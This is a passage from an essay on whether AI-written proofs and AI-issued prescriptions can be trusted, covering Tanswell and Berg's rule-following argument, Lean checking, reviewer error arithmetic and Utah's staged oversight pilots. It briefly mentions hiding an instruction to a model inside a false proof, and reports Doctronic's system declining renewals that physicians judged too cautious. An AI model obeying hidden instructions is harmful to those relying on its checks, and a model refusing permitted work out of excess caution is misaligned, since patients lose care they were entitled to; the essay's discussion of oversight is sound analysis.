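Tanswell and Berg go further than Kontorovich, arguing that a model's proofs could not provide proper mathematical justification even if the model became arbitrarily reliable. Their argument adapts a puzzle about following rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when the total is no more than some enormous number n, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only seen totals below n has seen nothing that distinguishes the two operations.

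A model also learns from a finite number of examples, so it may have picked up quus instead of plus, or an equally deviant version of any other concept. Testing can't rule this out, because a model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it writes 5.

If so, a long record of correct proofs makes the next one only probably correct. Tanswell and Berg compare this with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random numbers to check whether a large number is prime. A number that isn't prime passes each round with probability at most one quarter, so the chance that it passes 50 rounds is below 10⁻³⁰. Fifty rounds may well be more reliable than a long human proof, but mathematicians don't count them as a proof. Tanswell and Berg conclude that mathematical justification requires something other than reliability, such as that an expert can become convinced just by considering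 each step.

One objection is that people also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience has shown deviant concepts to be rare among people and easy to correct, whereas models respond in strange and arbitrary ways. But if a good record counts in favor of people, it should also count in favor of models, so a model's reliability matters after all. Much of Tanswell and Berg's evidence of strange behavior also comes from very old models, which could prove that √2 is irrational but often failed with √3.

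A stronger reply is that, even if everything Tanswell and Berg say about how models learn is true, an expert who follows every step of a proof doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. If line 1,389 contains "2 + 2 = 5", the expert can see that it is wrong. Tanswell and Berg agree that a model's proof is the kind of thing a mathematician can check, but they consider thorough checking of any complex proof "largely a mirage". That may be true of many long proofs, but some model-written proofs are short, so it can't show that model-written proofs never provide mathematical justification.

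They also doubt that a proof-checking program can solve the problem. A model translating an ordinary proof into Lean may mistranslate it, perhaps into something trivially true. Someone could also hide an instruction to the model in the text of a false proof. But a person can guard against these risks by reading the formal statement, and Lean will reject a false step such as 2 + 2 = 5 on any line of the proof.

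The remaining question is whether a person can know a theorem by trusting a computer. Philosophers were already arguing about this in 1979, after a computer had checked the many cases in the proof of the four color theorem. Mathematicians have largely accepted the theorem, and the doubt about it has nothing to do with language models.

### Looking for rare mistakes

Tanswell and Berg's more practical argument borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's image of a "reverse centaur", a horse's head on human legs. The machine does the creative work and a person watches for mistakes. People are bad at this because they can't stay alert for something that rarely happens. Mathematicians often check a proof by asking whether the overall idea is sound and the tools are suitable, which works because competent authors seldom go wrong in the routine parts. But a model might make a mistake anywhere, in prose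 that reads like an expert's. Plevris and colleagues, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, found in 2023 that chatbots' wrong solutions to mathematics problems were often long, detailed and professional in style.

Tanswell and Berg infer that checking becomes harder as models improve, which is plausible, but the checked work need not get worse. If a share e of the outputs is wrong and checkers miss a share m of those, then e × m of the outputs are wrong and undetected. Suppose a better model reduces e from 10 percent to 1 percent, and bored checkers now miss 60 percent of the errors instead of 20 percent. Undetected errors still fall from 2 percent of all outputs to 0.6 percent. Even if the checkers stopped reading altogether, the figure would be 1 percent, which is still below the original 2 percent.

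The danger is greater when people use a better model for riskier work because they believe someone is checking it. A missed error then does more harm, and the checker may have contributed almost nothing.

### Many papers and many copies

Kontorovich's example depends partly on volume, and models can produce text much faster than people. Readers who check papers by hand don't gain time when papers become easier to write. Chow mentioned that the computer science section of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, had begun rejecting review articles and position papers because language models made them too easy to produce. Volume can therefore overwhelm reviewers even if the average paper is no worse than before. But the volume depends on how people use models, and a developer can reduce the burden on readers by releasing only results that come with machine-checked proofs.

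Copies of a model also share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have an unusual combination of symptoms that 5 percent of doctors misread. About 50 patients will get the wrong treatment. If a single model is used to diagnose all 1,000, and there is a 5 percent chance that it learned the same misconception, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number is likely to be close to either zero or 1,000.

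One advantage of shared mistakes is that a single correction can fix them everywhere. In Doctronic's trial, the system declined to recommend renewal in 28 percent of cases, and physicians considered about 31 percent of those decisions too cautious. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system in response. It would be much harder for a medical authority to make thousands of doctors slightly less cautious.

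### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Hospitals supervise new doctors closely and then give them more independence, so a doctor's early need for supervision isn't usually seen as a permanent defect. Utah is trying something similar with an AI system from Nolla Health that began issuing first-time acne prescriptions in the fall of 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward, every day. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week.

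If reviewers found no errors in 500 cases, the true error rate would be below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At a rate of 0.6 percent, the chance of 500 correct prescriptions in a row is

0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Adding the first 100 patients would lower the limit to 0.5 percent, and a single error among the 500 would raise it to about 0.9 percent. An error rate of 0.6 percent would still mean 60 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000, so a record without errors would justify less checking only if the possible harm were small.

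The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error, that cases are independent, and that later patients resemble the first 500. It also applies only to the version of the system that the physicians reviewed. And physicians are unlikely to review 500 cases without objecting to any. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations, and at exactly 96 percent they would object to about 20 in 500. Someone has to decide which objections point to errors and which are differences of opinion, and Doctronic's results show that a second physician may well side with the system.

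Weekly samples are better at detecting a general decline than a particular mistake. If 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong and a physician reads 20 a week, about 18 percent of weekly samples will contain an error. Doctronic plans to review 10 percent of cases in its own second stage, so an isolated mistake there will have a 90 percent chance of going unreviewed.

Nolla's system is acceptable with so little checking largely because its task is narrow. It chooses from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. These restrictions limit the harm from an undetected error even before a physician looks at a case.

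The state has also partly settled who answers for mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. A patient can't hold the model to account but may be able to sue the company.

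In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's program, which the board had learned about only after its launch. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.
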